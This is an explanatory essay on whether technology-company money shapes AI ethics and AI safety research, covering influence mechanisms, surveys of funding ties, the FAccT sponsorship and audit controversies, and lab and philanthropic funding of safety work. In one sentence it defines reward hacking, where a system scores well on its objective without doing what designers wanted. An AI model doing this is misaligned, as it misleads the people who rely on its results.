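# Does Industry Money Shape Research on AI Ethics and AI Safety?

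## How can a funder steer research without corrupting anyone?

Technology companies are a major source of money for academic research on the effects of their own products, and they hold much of the data it needs. They give grants and fellowships, run joint projects with universities and employ large research teams. Critics argue that these arrangements bias the study of artificial intelligence (AI) towards conclusions that suit the companies. Their criticism covers two fields, AI ethics and AI safety, whose members seldom work together and often doubt each other's priorities.

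AI ethics research covers the present social effects of AI, such as unfair decisions, surveillance, labour conditions and concentrated power. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its researchers tend to see a biased system as the product of the institutions that built and deployed it, so they look to regulation and legal liability as well as better code. Many of them suspect that AI safety helps AI companies, and that talk of a future catastrophe draws money, talent and attention away from harms that already fall on marginalised groups.

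AI safety research aims to make advanced AI reliable and controllable, and especially to prevent catastrophes. It began with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that people might lose control of a machine far more capable than themselves. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned this worry into five engineering problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. Safety researchers usually complain that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model. They could also be suspicious of industry money, since a company can pay for a fairness audit of today's product and keep building more powerful systems. But the best-known charges that industry has captured AI ethics come from people close to that field. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023)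 cites one such critique, which found conflicts of interest in peer review at FAccT, a leading AI ethics conference.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers have little contact. In 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of co-author links joined people in the same field. But they sorted papers by keyword, and about half of the authors with two or more papers had a mix of work from both fields, so the fields are less separate than the 83% suggests.

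### Three claims that need different evidence

People in this debate often make three claims together: that financial ties exist, that the ties change what researchers study, and that the change serves the funder. But ties could exist without changing what researchers study, and a change in what they study might not serve the funder.

Counting researchers' ties to industry requires checking grants, past employers and joint projects, because authors' declarations are unreliable. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) found more than a thousand people listed on Meta's research blog as recipients of its funding or fellowships. A search of OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, found only 472 publications in which independent academics acknowledged Meta funding. These figures don't give a rate of non-disclosure, because one counts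 people and the other counts papers, but one would expect a thousand funded researchers to produce more than 472 papers.

Counting researchers' ties to industry cannot show whether the money influenced them. That requires some idea of what they would have studied without it, perhaps from comparing their topics before and after a grant, or from looking at similar applicants who narrowly missed one. If their topics never changed, the company may have picked them for those topics. In that case the money would not have corrupted the individuals, but it might still have shifted the field as a whole.

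Showing that a change in research serves the funder requires comparing the direction of the change with the funder's interest. In medicine, studies funded by drug and device makers routinely report greater effectiveness than other studies do. Internal documents can also help if they show what a company hoped to get. But a change can serve the funder without the funder having intended it. A firm may fund work because its engineers find it useful, and that work may also happen to lead to gentler regulation.

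### Six routes of influence

Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe ways industry can influence research without fraud. Their paper is a perspective piece that argues from selected cases, and most of its technology cases concern social media, particularly Meta. It provides decent evidence that each mechanism can operate in a technology company, but poor evidence of how often this happens. Applying their account to AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, is an inference.

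The simplest way is to bury internal research. Scientists inside technology companies generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish, so a company that finds harm can keep the finding secret. In November 2025, lawyers for US school districts accused Meta of doing this with Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen looked at what happened when people stopped using Facebook. According to the filing, as reported by Carrier Management (2025), people who stopped for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and Meta then called off further work. Legal Reader quotes a different explanation from Meta's spokesman, who said Mercury was a pilot to test whether a staged design could overcome expectation effects, and that it could not. His objection is reasonable, since people who quit Facebook know they have quit and may expect to feel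 better.

Dozens of states brought a separate suit against Meta over harm to children, but no verdict has established what the company knew. Meta agreed in August 2026 to settle for up to almost $18 billion while denying all wrongdoing, according to Scientific American's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes*. A company can also have a sincere motive for silence. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury the firm should keep its user research internal because outsiders would misinterpret it.

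The public evidence on AI companies is thinner. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract a paper on the problems of large language models; Google has said that she resigned. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* quotes Brad Carson, a former university president who now chairs a political fund backed by the AI lab Anthropic. Carson said that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new technology employers would not let them publish, but he did not name the employers.

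Selective publishing can make the results a company does release misleading. In 2023 Facebook employees published a study in which hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several key accounts at once. But Facebook had acted in response to a surge during the protests of 2020, and hate speech peaked and declined across all platforms in that period, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on an intervention that failed. They think this was more likely the first attempt that gave a good result than the first attempt Facebook made. This is a guess that outsiders can't check without the company's records.

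Choices that may each look reasonable can bias a study's design. An early Meta study of well-being accepted a benefit at p < 0.1, where p is the chance of seeing a result at least that large if there were no real effect. When Meta and academics studied the 2020 US election, they used a stricter rule that corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. Leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after, so the team reported no significant effect. The same result would have counted under the well-being study's looser standard. This difference in standards made the benefit easier to establish than the harm, but it need not reflect any plan, since correcting for many outcomes is good practice and the two papers appeared fourteen years apart.

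The election project had another design problem. Meta ran 63 temporary measures against harmful content while the researchers were measuring that content's effects, and the published papers did not disclose them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting factories with air filters only while someone measures the pollution. The project's researchers had preregistered their studies by publicly filing their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand.

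Industrial selection means funding researchers whose honest views or methods already suit the funder, so that their work comes to dominate. Firms can also select researchers by giving them access to data. The two academics who led the election project already had ties to Meta. They chose their own team, but only from people who had taken part in Social Science One, an earlier data-sharing programme with the company, and Meta had to approve every experimental design. The project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". Top journals favour large datasets, so researchers who get access also gain an advantage over their peers. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) tries to measure how much firms invest in particular scientists in this way.

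In industrial distraction, a company funds or promotes sound research on causes of a harm other than its own product. The main example in *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) is Coca-Cola's support for research on exercise. Lack of exercise does contribute to obesity, and the scientists' work was often good. O'Connor and Freeborn use sneezing to explain how such research affects a reader. Someone who sees a 50% chance that they have a cold and a 50% chance that the pollen count is high should raise the chance of a cold to about 65% when they start to sneeze. If they then learn that the pollen count is high, they should lower that figure, because pollen already accounts for the sneezing. Similarly, true evidence about exercise can lead a perfectly rational reader to blame soda less.

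Tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and air pollution to similar effect, and *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) compares Big Tech with the tobacco industry. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give a technology example, a 2015 Facebook study which argued that users bore more responsibility for polarisation than the company's algorithm did. The finding could be correct and still shift attention from the product's design to its users.

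Companies' control over access to data affects even researchers who take no company money. Most social media platforms gave academics wide access in the mid-2010s but cut it back after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Meta has since closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers used to track what spread on its platforms. Participants in Social Science One waited almost two years for their data. They had published several papers before anyone discovered that the dataset lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Nothing indicates that Meta omitted them on purpose. Privacy is a real reason to limit access, but Facebook gave private companies less restricted data for free.

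### Selection in an invented field and a real one

In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 50 study technical fixes to AI systems and 50 study harms that arise when the systems are used. Everyone writes one paper a year, so each topic makes up half of the literature. A company likes the technical work and gives 20 people in that group enough funding to triple their output. Those 20 now write 60 papers a year, their 30 unfunded colleagues write 30, and the harms group still writes 50. Technical fixes now account for 90 of the 140 papers, or 64%, even though no researcher has changed their views or distorted a result.

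The shift can then grow. If new doctoral students join supervisors in proportion to how much each one publishes, 64% of the next intake will train in technical fixes. If a public funder reserves its grants for people with at least two papers a year, it will choose only the company's 20.

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) found this pattern in heart medicine. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the irregular beats stopped, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look effective. Morganroth had held the same views before he worked with drug companies. The companies funded the quick method and arranged for him to chair a conference on how the US regulator should evaluate the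 drugs. They cancelled Winkle's contracts after he identified potentially deadly side effects. The quick method became the default, even for researchers without company money. A large randomised trial then showed that the drugs sharply raised the risk of death. By one estimate, they killed at least tens of thousands of people.

Money might still have swayed these doctors without their noticing, so Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which funding could not directly change anyone's beliefs. Twenty simulated researchers choose between two treatments, one that works 50% of the time and one that works 45%. Each measures success in a slightly different way, shares results with colleagues and updates beliefs using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method favors the worse treatment by more than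 a set margin, and newcomers tend to copy the methods of productive colleagues.

Differences in method misled the group fairly often even with no company present. Company money made this worse, and more money made it worse still. If everyone measured success the same way, the company had no differences to select among and the effect vanished. An independent funder that rewarded the most productive researchers did further damage, because company money had already raised the output of the researchers it supported. The group did much better when that funder ignored company-funded trials in judging merit.

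*Industry influencing collective scientific reasoning* (Schöppl, 2025) used a different simulation, in which companies filter private research or direct scientists to uninformative experiments. It also found a plausible threat to collective judgement. Such simulations show that the effect follows from certain assumptions, but they cannot measure its size in AI research.

### Why honesty and peer review leave the effect in place

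Peer reviewers judge one manuscript at a time. Even if reviewers in the invented field rejected every weak paper on either topic, the imbalance would remain, because it comes from how many sound papers each group has the money to write. Honesty would not correct it either, because the 20 researchers can truthfully say that the money did not change their opinions.

Disclosure mainly warns readers that funding may have influenced a researcher. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) points to psychological evidence that grants and gifts influence even people who are confident of their own integrity. But disclosure doesn't show what the field would have produced under other funding. Preregistration also has a gap, because a company can look at its own data before deciding whether to propose a study.

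Universities add to the pressure when they count industry grants toward promotion. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) argues that firms can advance the careers of researchers who support their interests, and that universities should stop treating these grants as a sign of performance. It also argues that industry funding for an area of research is acceptable if the terms protect academic freedom.

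Selection by itself doesn't make any paper wrong, either. In the invented field, all 50 papers on harms are still there, and readers have 40 more papers than before. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* cites a 2005 finding that industry-funded academics publish more and can take up more novel questions. The heart drugs did damage because the favoured method gave the wrong answer to a medical question. A change in the mix of topics does damage less directly, if students, journalists or regulators judge a subject's importance by how much work there is on it.

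The original even split was not a neutral baseline either. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay on how philosophers write about AI, argues that philosophy journals and grant-makers favour people who criticise the technology, which is a selection pressure in the other direction. Anyone who calls the 64% a distortion has to say what mix of work the field should have, and why.

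## What has been measured about Big Tech money in AI ethics?

Much of the debate about company money in AI ethics relies on figures from *The Grey Hoodie Project*, which the brothers Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla published at a conference in 2021. Mohamed was a doctoral student in machine learning at Toronto who had interned at Google, and Moustafa was at Harvard Medical School. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry effort to recruit friendly scientists. The brothers compared how tobacco companies used academic funding with how Big Tech behaves, defining Big Tech as 14 companies including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI.

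The Abdallas identified four aims behind the tobacco industry's research funding and looked for a parallel to each in Big Tech. The first aim was to look socially responsible. The tobacco companies' research council paid for plenty of good science, most of it unrelated to smoking, and jurors in a 1990 liability trial saw a list of the universities it had supported. The Abdallas compare this with a $20 million programme on fairness in AI that Amazon sponsored jointly with the US National Science Foundation.

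The second aim was to influence universities and their events. Imperial Tobacco stopped funding a law conference at the University of Toronto after law students there helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. The Abdallas looked at ethics workshops held between 2015 and 2019 at NeurIPS, the top machine learning conference. All but one had an organiser with a current or recent Big Tech job. The exception was a workshop on finance, run by the heads of AI at four big banks.

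The third aim was to steer the questions that scientists ask, for example by paying for basic cancer biology instead of research on smoking. The example from technology is that Google reportedly told its researchers to "strike a positive tone". The last aim was to find and use sympathetic academics. Philip Morris sought European scientists with no tobacco links to testify against limits on second-hand smoke. Google's Eric Schmidt cited a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it.

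The Abdallas argue that the incentives distort research whatever anyone intends, and they do not claim that Big Tech set out to do any of this. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release internal documents that showed historians what the companies wanted, but the brothers had no such documents from technology companies. They also point out that Google itself used this argument about incentives when it dismissed critical research because a rival, Oracle, had funded the group behind it.

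The tobacco comparison is loose, as the Abdallas admit. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and it is much easier to show that smoking caused a death than that a recommendation algorithm damaged democracy. The Abdallas chose the comparison partly to provoke. Colleagues who had trusted peer review to catch any bias took the problem more seriously once they imagined a tobacco company paying for the work. Academics at another conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial", according to *The paper has been very divisive* (Williams, 2021). The comparison works reasonably well as a list of things to look for, but most of the technology examples are single incidents, which can't show how common the behaviour is.

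### Counting funded faculty

The Abdallas listed the 267 tenure-track research faculty in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley and searched public CVs and websites for records of company money. They counted 49 of them as working on AI ethics because each had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. "Any financial tie" in the table below includes grants, company money during a doctorate or postdoc, and past work for a company, even as an intern.

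| Faculty group | Big Tech grant or award | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

These percentages leave out everyone whose funding the Abdallas could not establish. Among the 49 ethics faculty, that was 16 people. If none of the 16 ever had a Big Tech grant, the share of ethics faculty who did is 39%, and if all of them had one, it is 71%. The 97% is also biased upward because people with ties are easier to classify. A single internship on a CV counts as a tie, but counting someone as free of ties takes a record complete enough to rule out grants, student funding and jobs. At least 65% of all 49 have a tie.

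AI faculty in general had Big Tech grants at the same rate as the ethics faculty, 58%, so these data provide no evidence that companies singled out ethicists. Having a tie of any kind was more common among the ethics faculty, at 32 of 33 people compared with 88% of AI faculty. But 88% of 33 is about 29, and a difference of three people is too small to support a conclusion.

The measure is also very broad. A summer internship 15 years ago counts as much as a current grant, and one co-authored fairness paper is enough to count someone as an ethics researcher. The Abdallas worry that repeated, pleasant contact with companies makes the companies' view of ethics seem natural. They say they don't think a scholarship consciously biases a professor a decade later. They may be right about the effect of repeated contact, but counting ties can't test it. The sample also covers only computer science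 departments, so it leaves out the philosophers, lawyers and sociologists who do much of the field's most critical work.

The online version of the paper has an error in its figures for AI faculty with any tie. The rows for Stanford and Berkeley repeat those schools' figures for ethics faculty, so the four schools add up to 61 people with ties instead of the stated total of 75. The total is probably right, because it leaves 62 AI faculty for those two schools, which matches the paper's other tables.

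The Abdallas also searched *Nature* and *Science* for commentary on the social effects of AI. They found 17 such articles by academics or industry researchers, and 10 of them (59%) had at least one author with a past or present tie to Big Tech. The sample is small, and an article counts as tied even if only one of its authors has a tie.

Later papers have overstated these findings. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) describes the 59% as a share of papers in "top AI journals". A caption in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) extends the result for four departments to "the large majority of academic CS faculty".

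### Later counts in language processing and social media

In a later and larger survey, *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), Mohamed Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues checked the CVs of 681 authors from a leading conference on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. Among faculty with information online, 66% had received industry money. The rate was 72% in the United States and 69% in China, but 38% in Europe. These figures again suggest that AI ethicists are not unusual in receiving industry money, and that four North American departments are a poor guide to the rest of the world.

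The share of papers with company funding is much lower than the share of researchers who have ever received it. Gnewuch and Ruas examined almost 50,000 papers from ten top AI conferences and found that 10% of those from 2018 to 2022 acknowledged industry funding, while 51% had funding from public or non-profit bodies. The industry share peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% by 2022. These figures are minimums because some authors may not name their funders.

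Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, counted authors' employers instead of grants. Of 58,687 NLP papers, 27.65% had at least one author who listed a company affiliation, and the share was above one in three in 2024. They treat every such affiliation as a conflict of interest, meaning a stake that could bias a judgement, whether or not it does. The share depends heavily on which companies and venues are counted. For 2022, Bosten and Kleinberg put it at 36%, while Abdalla and colleagues put it at 14%, using papers from the same archive. Abdalla and colleagues counted only the 100 largest listed technology companies and covered more of the minor venues.

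Unlike these studies, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, from January 2026, examines how the topics of papers relate to what companies might want. It covers a neighbouring field, whose researchers also study the effects of technology products and depend on the companies for data. Its sample was 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. The team searched public records for each author's funding from, work for or collaboration with Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, and kept only ties recent enough that the journal's rules would require authors to declare them.

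By that standard, 49% of the articles had a disclosable tie, but only 20% showed any link to industry in the published text. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie. Only 21% of individual authors had any ties, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company support. The real numbers are probably higher, because when the researchers checked the public records against journal editors' CVs, the records included just 14% of the years in which a company had funded those editors.

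Among articles with an academic editor, about a third had an editor with recent industry ties. The study combines such figures to estimate that about 80% of the articles had a tie among their authors, editors or reviewers. This estimate is less reliable than the 49% figure because it depends on 82 reviewers who agreed to be named, and it counts an article as tied if a single reviewer had once written a paper with a Google employee.

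The researchers also sorted the articles into five topics. Articles with industry ties were unusually common in work on why people share misinformation, which tends to examine users' choices, and scarce in work on how platforms behave. Industrial distraction would be expected to produce this pattern, but articles on mental health and political behaviour had about the usual share of ties, even though companies have a lot at stake in those topics too. The researchers do not call the skew causal. They can't tell whether the companies changed anyone's interests or chose people who already had them, and they didn't examine whether tied papers reached conclusions more favourable to the companies within a topic. The study is still the best evidence so far that industry ties are associated with topic in research on technology's harms.

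### Google and the Partnership on AI

The evidence of interference is more direct for companies' own employees. Dave and Dastin's *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (Reuters, 2020) reports that Google began a "sensitive topics" review that year, asking researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before taking up subjects such as face analysis or categorising people by race or gender. Reuters also reported that the list of sensitive topics included bias in Google's own services, and that in at least three cases Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. Google declined to comment, but the story quotes an internal page which explained that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

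The famous phrase came from one senior manager reviewing one study of content recommendation. The manager added, "This doesn't mean we should hide from the real challenges". The Abdallas overstate the remark by presenting it as a general order to Google's scientists. The review policy and the three interventions are better evidence of Google's control over its research.

Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, came to a head in December 2020. In a student report, *Big Tech Companies' Impact on Research*, Hassanpour, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) recount that she says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned and later added that her paper on large language models was not good enough. They also write that Google wanted her to retract the paper or remove the company's name from it. If so, Google tried to distance itself from a critical paper, whichever account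 of her exit is right. The paper still appeared at FAccT the next year.

However, Gebru worked for Google, and a professor with a Google grant is in a different position. The Abdallas suggest that companies may put grant applications through similar public relations checks, but they offer no evidence.

In 2016, Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon helped found the Partnership on AI (PAI) to study AI's effects and work out best practices with universities and charities. The human rights group Access Now resigned in October 2020 after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, it complained that civil society's role was shrinking and said that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". Critics cite this as a case of ethics washing, the use of ethics research or principles to look responsible without changing conduct.

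The letter supports that charge, but it comes from a group with a strong position of its own. Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition, while the Partnership took no position on whether anyone should use it, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI*. Some of the frustration came from that disagreement, which could have arisen in a body without company money.

### Capture at an ethics conference

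*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) describes how Pymetrics, which sold software that scores job applicants, funded a team at Northeastern University to audit that software. Pymetrics gave the team access to its source code and set the scope of the audit. Four of the audit paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive. The team found that the software met the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. FAccT accepted the audit paper in 2021, while its lead author sat on the conference's executive committee, and Pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited".

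Young and colleagues do not show that the audit contained errors. Their doubt that the team would have submitted a paper contradicting the company is plausible but unprovable. Their better objection is that the team accepted a narrow legal test as the meaning of fairness and so never asked whether this kind of software should rank job applicants. The case also illustrates the strongest reply to critics of industry ties, which is that outsiders often cannot study a system unless the company gives them access. Without the deal, there might have been no public audit of the source code.

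FAccT depended on money from companies, according to its own accounts. *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023) reports that companies provided 71% of the conference's $365,000 in sponsorship in 2022. Registration fees brought in $187,000, but the venue and other essentials cost $386,500. The steering committee turned down Google and Meta as sponsors that year but accepted $75,000 from DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google. A quarter of the committee's 72 members had ties to companies that often sponsor the conference.

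But sponsorship is a poor measure of a company's presence at a conference. Microsoft gave FAccT only $5,000 in 2022, yet listed 17 accepted papers among its contributions (Microsoft, 2022). A cap on sponsorship would hardly affect a company that takes part mainly through its staff.

Some people reply that most academic AI ethics is hostile to industry. FAccT published both Gebru's paper and Young and colleagues' attack on the conference, which a fully captured conference would be unlikely to do. The Abdallas think critics are probably a minority at such events, but they did not count them. Researchers who are hostile to industry could still favour some topics over others. They can criticise a company harshly for biased outputs, which its engineers can fix, and pay little attention to whether it should sell the product.

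### Disclosure or sequestration?

The main NLP association did not require a conflict-of-interest statement, and Bosten and Kleinberg suggest adding one to the submission form. Young and colleagues want a registry that tracks money by lab and department, because universities often pool funds and students may not know who pays them.

The social media study suggests that disclosure statements alone will not do much, since those journals already had disclosure rules and authors still left out most of their ties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* describes a prominent AI policy article in which five of the 17 authors did not disclose their company affiliations. One of the five was Meta's vice president for AI research. Even honest disclosure has limits. The Pymetrics paper openly described its funding and its authors' jobs, but the company still called the audit independent.

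The Abdallas favour sequestration, which means cutting financial links between an industry and the people who study it. They would apply it to research on technology's effects on society but still let companies fund work on technical problems. They suggest separating AI ethics from computer science, just as bioethics, according to VentureBeat's *What Big Tech and Big Tobacco research funding have in common*, is separate from medicine and biology. They also want laws that force companies to open their systems to unaffiliated academics. Without such laws, sequestration could leave independent researchers unable to examine those systems.

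Barocas and Hildebrandt estimate that FAccT would have fallen nearly $200,000 short in 2022 without sponsors. Charitable foundations could fill some of the gap, but many of them get their money from technology fortunes or invest in the same companies, and a conference that asks them for money competes with the civil society groups they support. Barocas and Hildebrandt recommended that no sponsor provide more than 20% of the total and that committee members not vote on their own employers or funders. Barocas works at Microsoft Research and declares this as a conflict of interest.

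The case for sequestration is strongest where a company pays for an evaluation of its own product, as Pymetrics did. It is weaker for AI ethics as a whole, because nobody has shown that grants changed what the field's researchers study. Disclosure takes little effort and makes other remedies possible, since a public funder can't give extra support to independent researchers without knowing who they are.

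Mohamed Abdalla has also proposed a compromise in which a central body would manage industry funding for elite universities. Companies would still pay, but if they had no say in who received the money, they could no longer favour researchers whose views already suited them. They could still threaten to stop paying, as Imperial Tobacco did in Toronto, so the body would need long-term commitments from them. Abdalla told Williams that he was not optimistic, because many senior computer scientists have close ties to industry and whichever university acts first will lose money.

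## Who pays for AI safety research, and on what terms?

AI companies already pay into safety research funds that other bodies manage, which is close to what Mohamed Abdalla proposed for universities. They also give some grants directly, and shares in these companies have made founders and employees rich enough to become major donors. A lab has the most control over who gets the money when it gives a grant itself, and less when the money passes through a shared fund or is donated by a former employee.

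### Grants from the labs

In December 2023, OpenAI, in partnership with former Google head Eric Schmidt, announced $10 million in grants for research on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. The call for proposals, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in the field, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

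OpenAI wrote the list of preferred topics and handled the applications itself. The list included weak-to-strong generalisation (whether a weak supervisor can control how a stronger model learns), interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and scalable oversight (using AI systems to help people check other AI systems). It also allowed for many other topics, such as honesty and resistance to attack. Still, a student who entered the field on one of these fellowships would have started on a topic that OpenAI had approved.

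In May 2024, only five months after the call, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team following the resignations of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Existing grants did not have to end with the team, but researchers who had entered the field because of them could no longer expect that team to fund a second project. Relying on one lab for funding is risky for researchers even if the lab never interferes with their results.

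Labs still give money directly, though some of the newer programmes are closer to AI ethics than to AI safety. Anthropic has launched a $5 million grant programme for independent research on how AI affects users' wellbeing, and has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on workers.

### Shared funds

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In late 2023, they and several philanthropic partners set up the AI Safety Fund with over $10 million. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund received more than 100 proposals for one cohort and awarded 11 grantees a total of more than $5 million.

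At first an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Forum took over. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that address urgent bottlenecks. Meridian's closure removed the outside manager between the companies and the applicants, though nothing suggests that the companies wanted it to close.

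The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs a larger fund called the Alignment Project. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic backed it from its launch in July 2025, alongside public agencies and charities, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Its staff shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Sixty got funding.

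OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund's money. Most projects cost between £50,000 and £1 million, so its grant would pay for at least five of them. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the grant would not influence the selection process and would let the fund support more projects that reviewers had already vetted. It argues that outside work is needed because labs are best placed to do research that requires their most advanced models and a lot of computing power, but have no such advantage in much conceptual and theoretical research. The winners include people whose work is far from the usual lab agenda, such as economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could govern AI systems.

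This arrangement is a good defence against industrial selection, but a company can still choose which funds to support. The fund's purpose, making AI systems follow human intent, was already public when OpenAI joined, and OpenAI could decline to contribute again. The 41 unsuccessful finalists would be a good comparison group for a study of whether grants change research.

### Fortunes made from lab shares

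These grants are small compared with the wealth that the labs' shares have created. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). The company raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and its shares opened 34% above their offer price (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). OpenAI has not yet listed. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), it delayed its planned listing to the first half of 2027 and lowered its fundraising targets after investors showed less interest than it expected.

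All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the combined pledges at $37.8 billion in early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, assuming each founder owned about 1.8%. If the company were worth $1.5 trillion and the founders' stakes were unchanged, the pledges would come to about $150 billion, but new share issues have probably reduced those stakes.

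Employees will give money too. Anthropic says that roughly half of its staff take part in donation matching (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). Under a scheme for early hires, the company added three dollars for every dollar they gave.

In October 2026 the company also announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund will receive 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the company were worth $1.5 trillion, the initial 5% would be worth $75 billion. None of it is reserved for AI safety research, and Anthropic says it will keep doing most of that research inside the company. It says the fund could instead make large donations to nonprofits and payments to particular groups of people, perhaps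 including workers who lose out because of AI. Anthropic will wholly own the fund, which may not use its shares for lobbying or political donations.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns 26% of the company and can appoint its board. Olson valued the stake at about $130 billion, but by December 2026 OpenAI was trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would make the stake worth $325 billion. The Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

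Forecasts of future giving are much larger. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would together hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away 10% of that would be $37 billion a year. The estimate covers every cause, including global health and animal welfare, and depends on share prices that have moved a lot since May.

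The biggest funder of AI safety today is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Most of the roughly $7 billion it has given away came from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded the company, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), its chief executive, Alexander Berger, discusses plans to give about $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities. Its safety grants are still large by the field's standards, including $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might be untrustworthy.

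Coefficient says it holds "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding". It also funds journalists who cover the field, including those at Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

### How money could weaken criticism without anyone asking

Critics worry that lab wealth will make safety groups less able to tell the labs to stop, even if no donor asks for silence. Their argument begins with the groups' expectations, since directors can adjust their plans to money that hasn't arrived. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He has written that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review its safety claims. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity group SecureBio, reasoned that if a large amount of Anthropic money was coming,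 his own donations would do more good before it arrived. The money might still fail to appear, since share prices can fall and new millionaires often put off giving.

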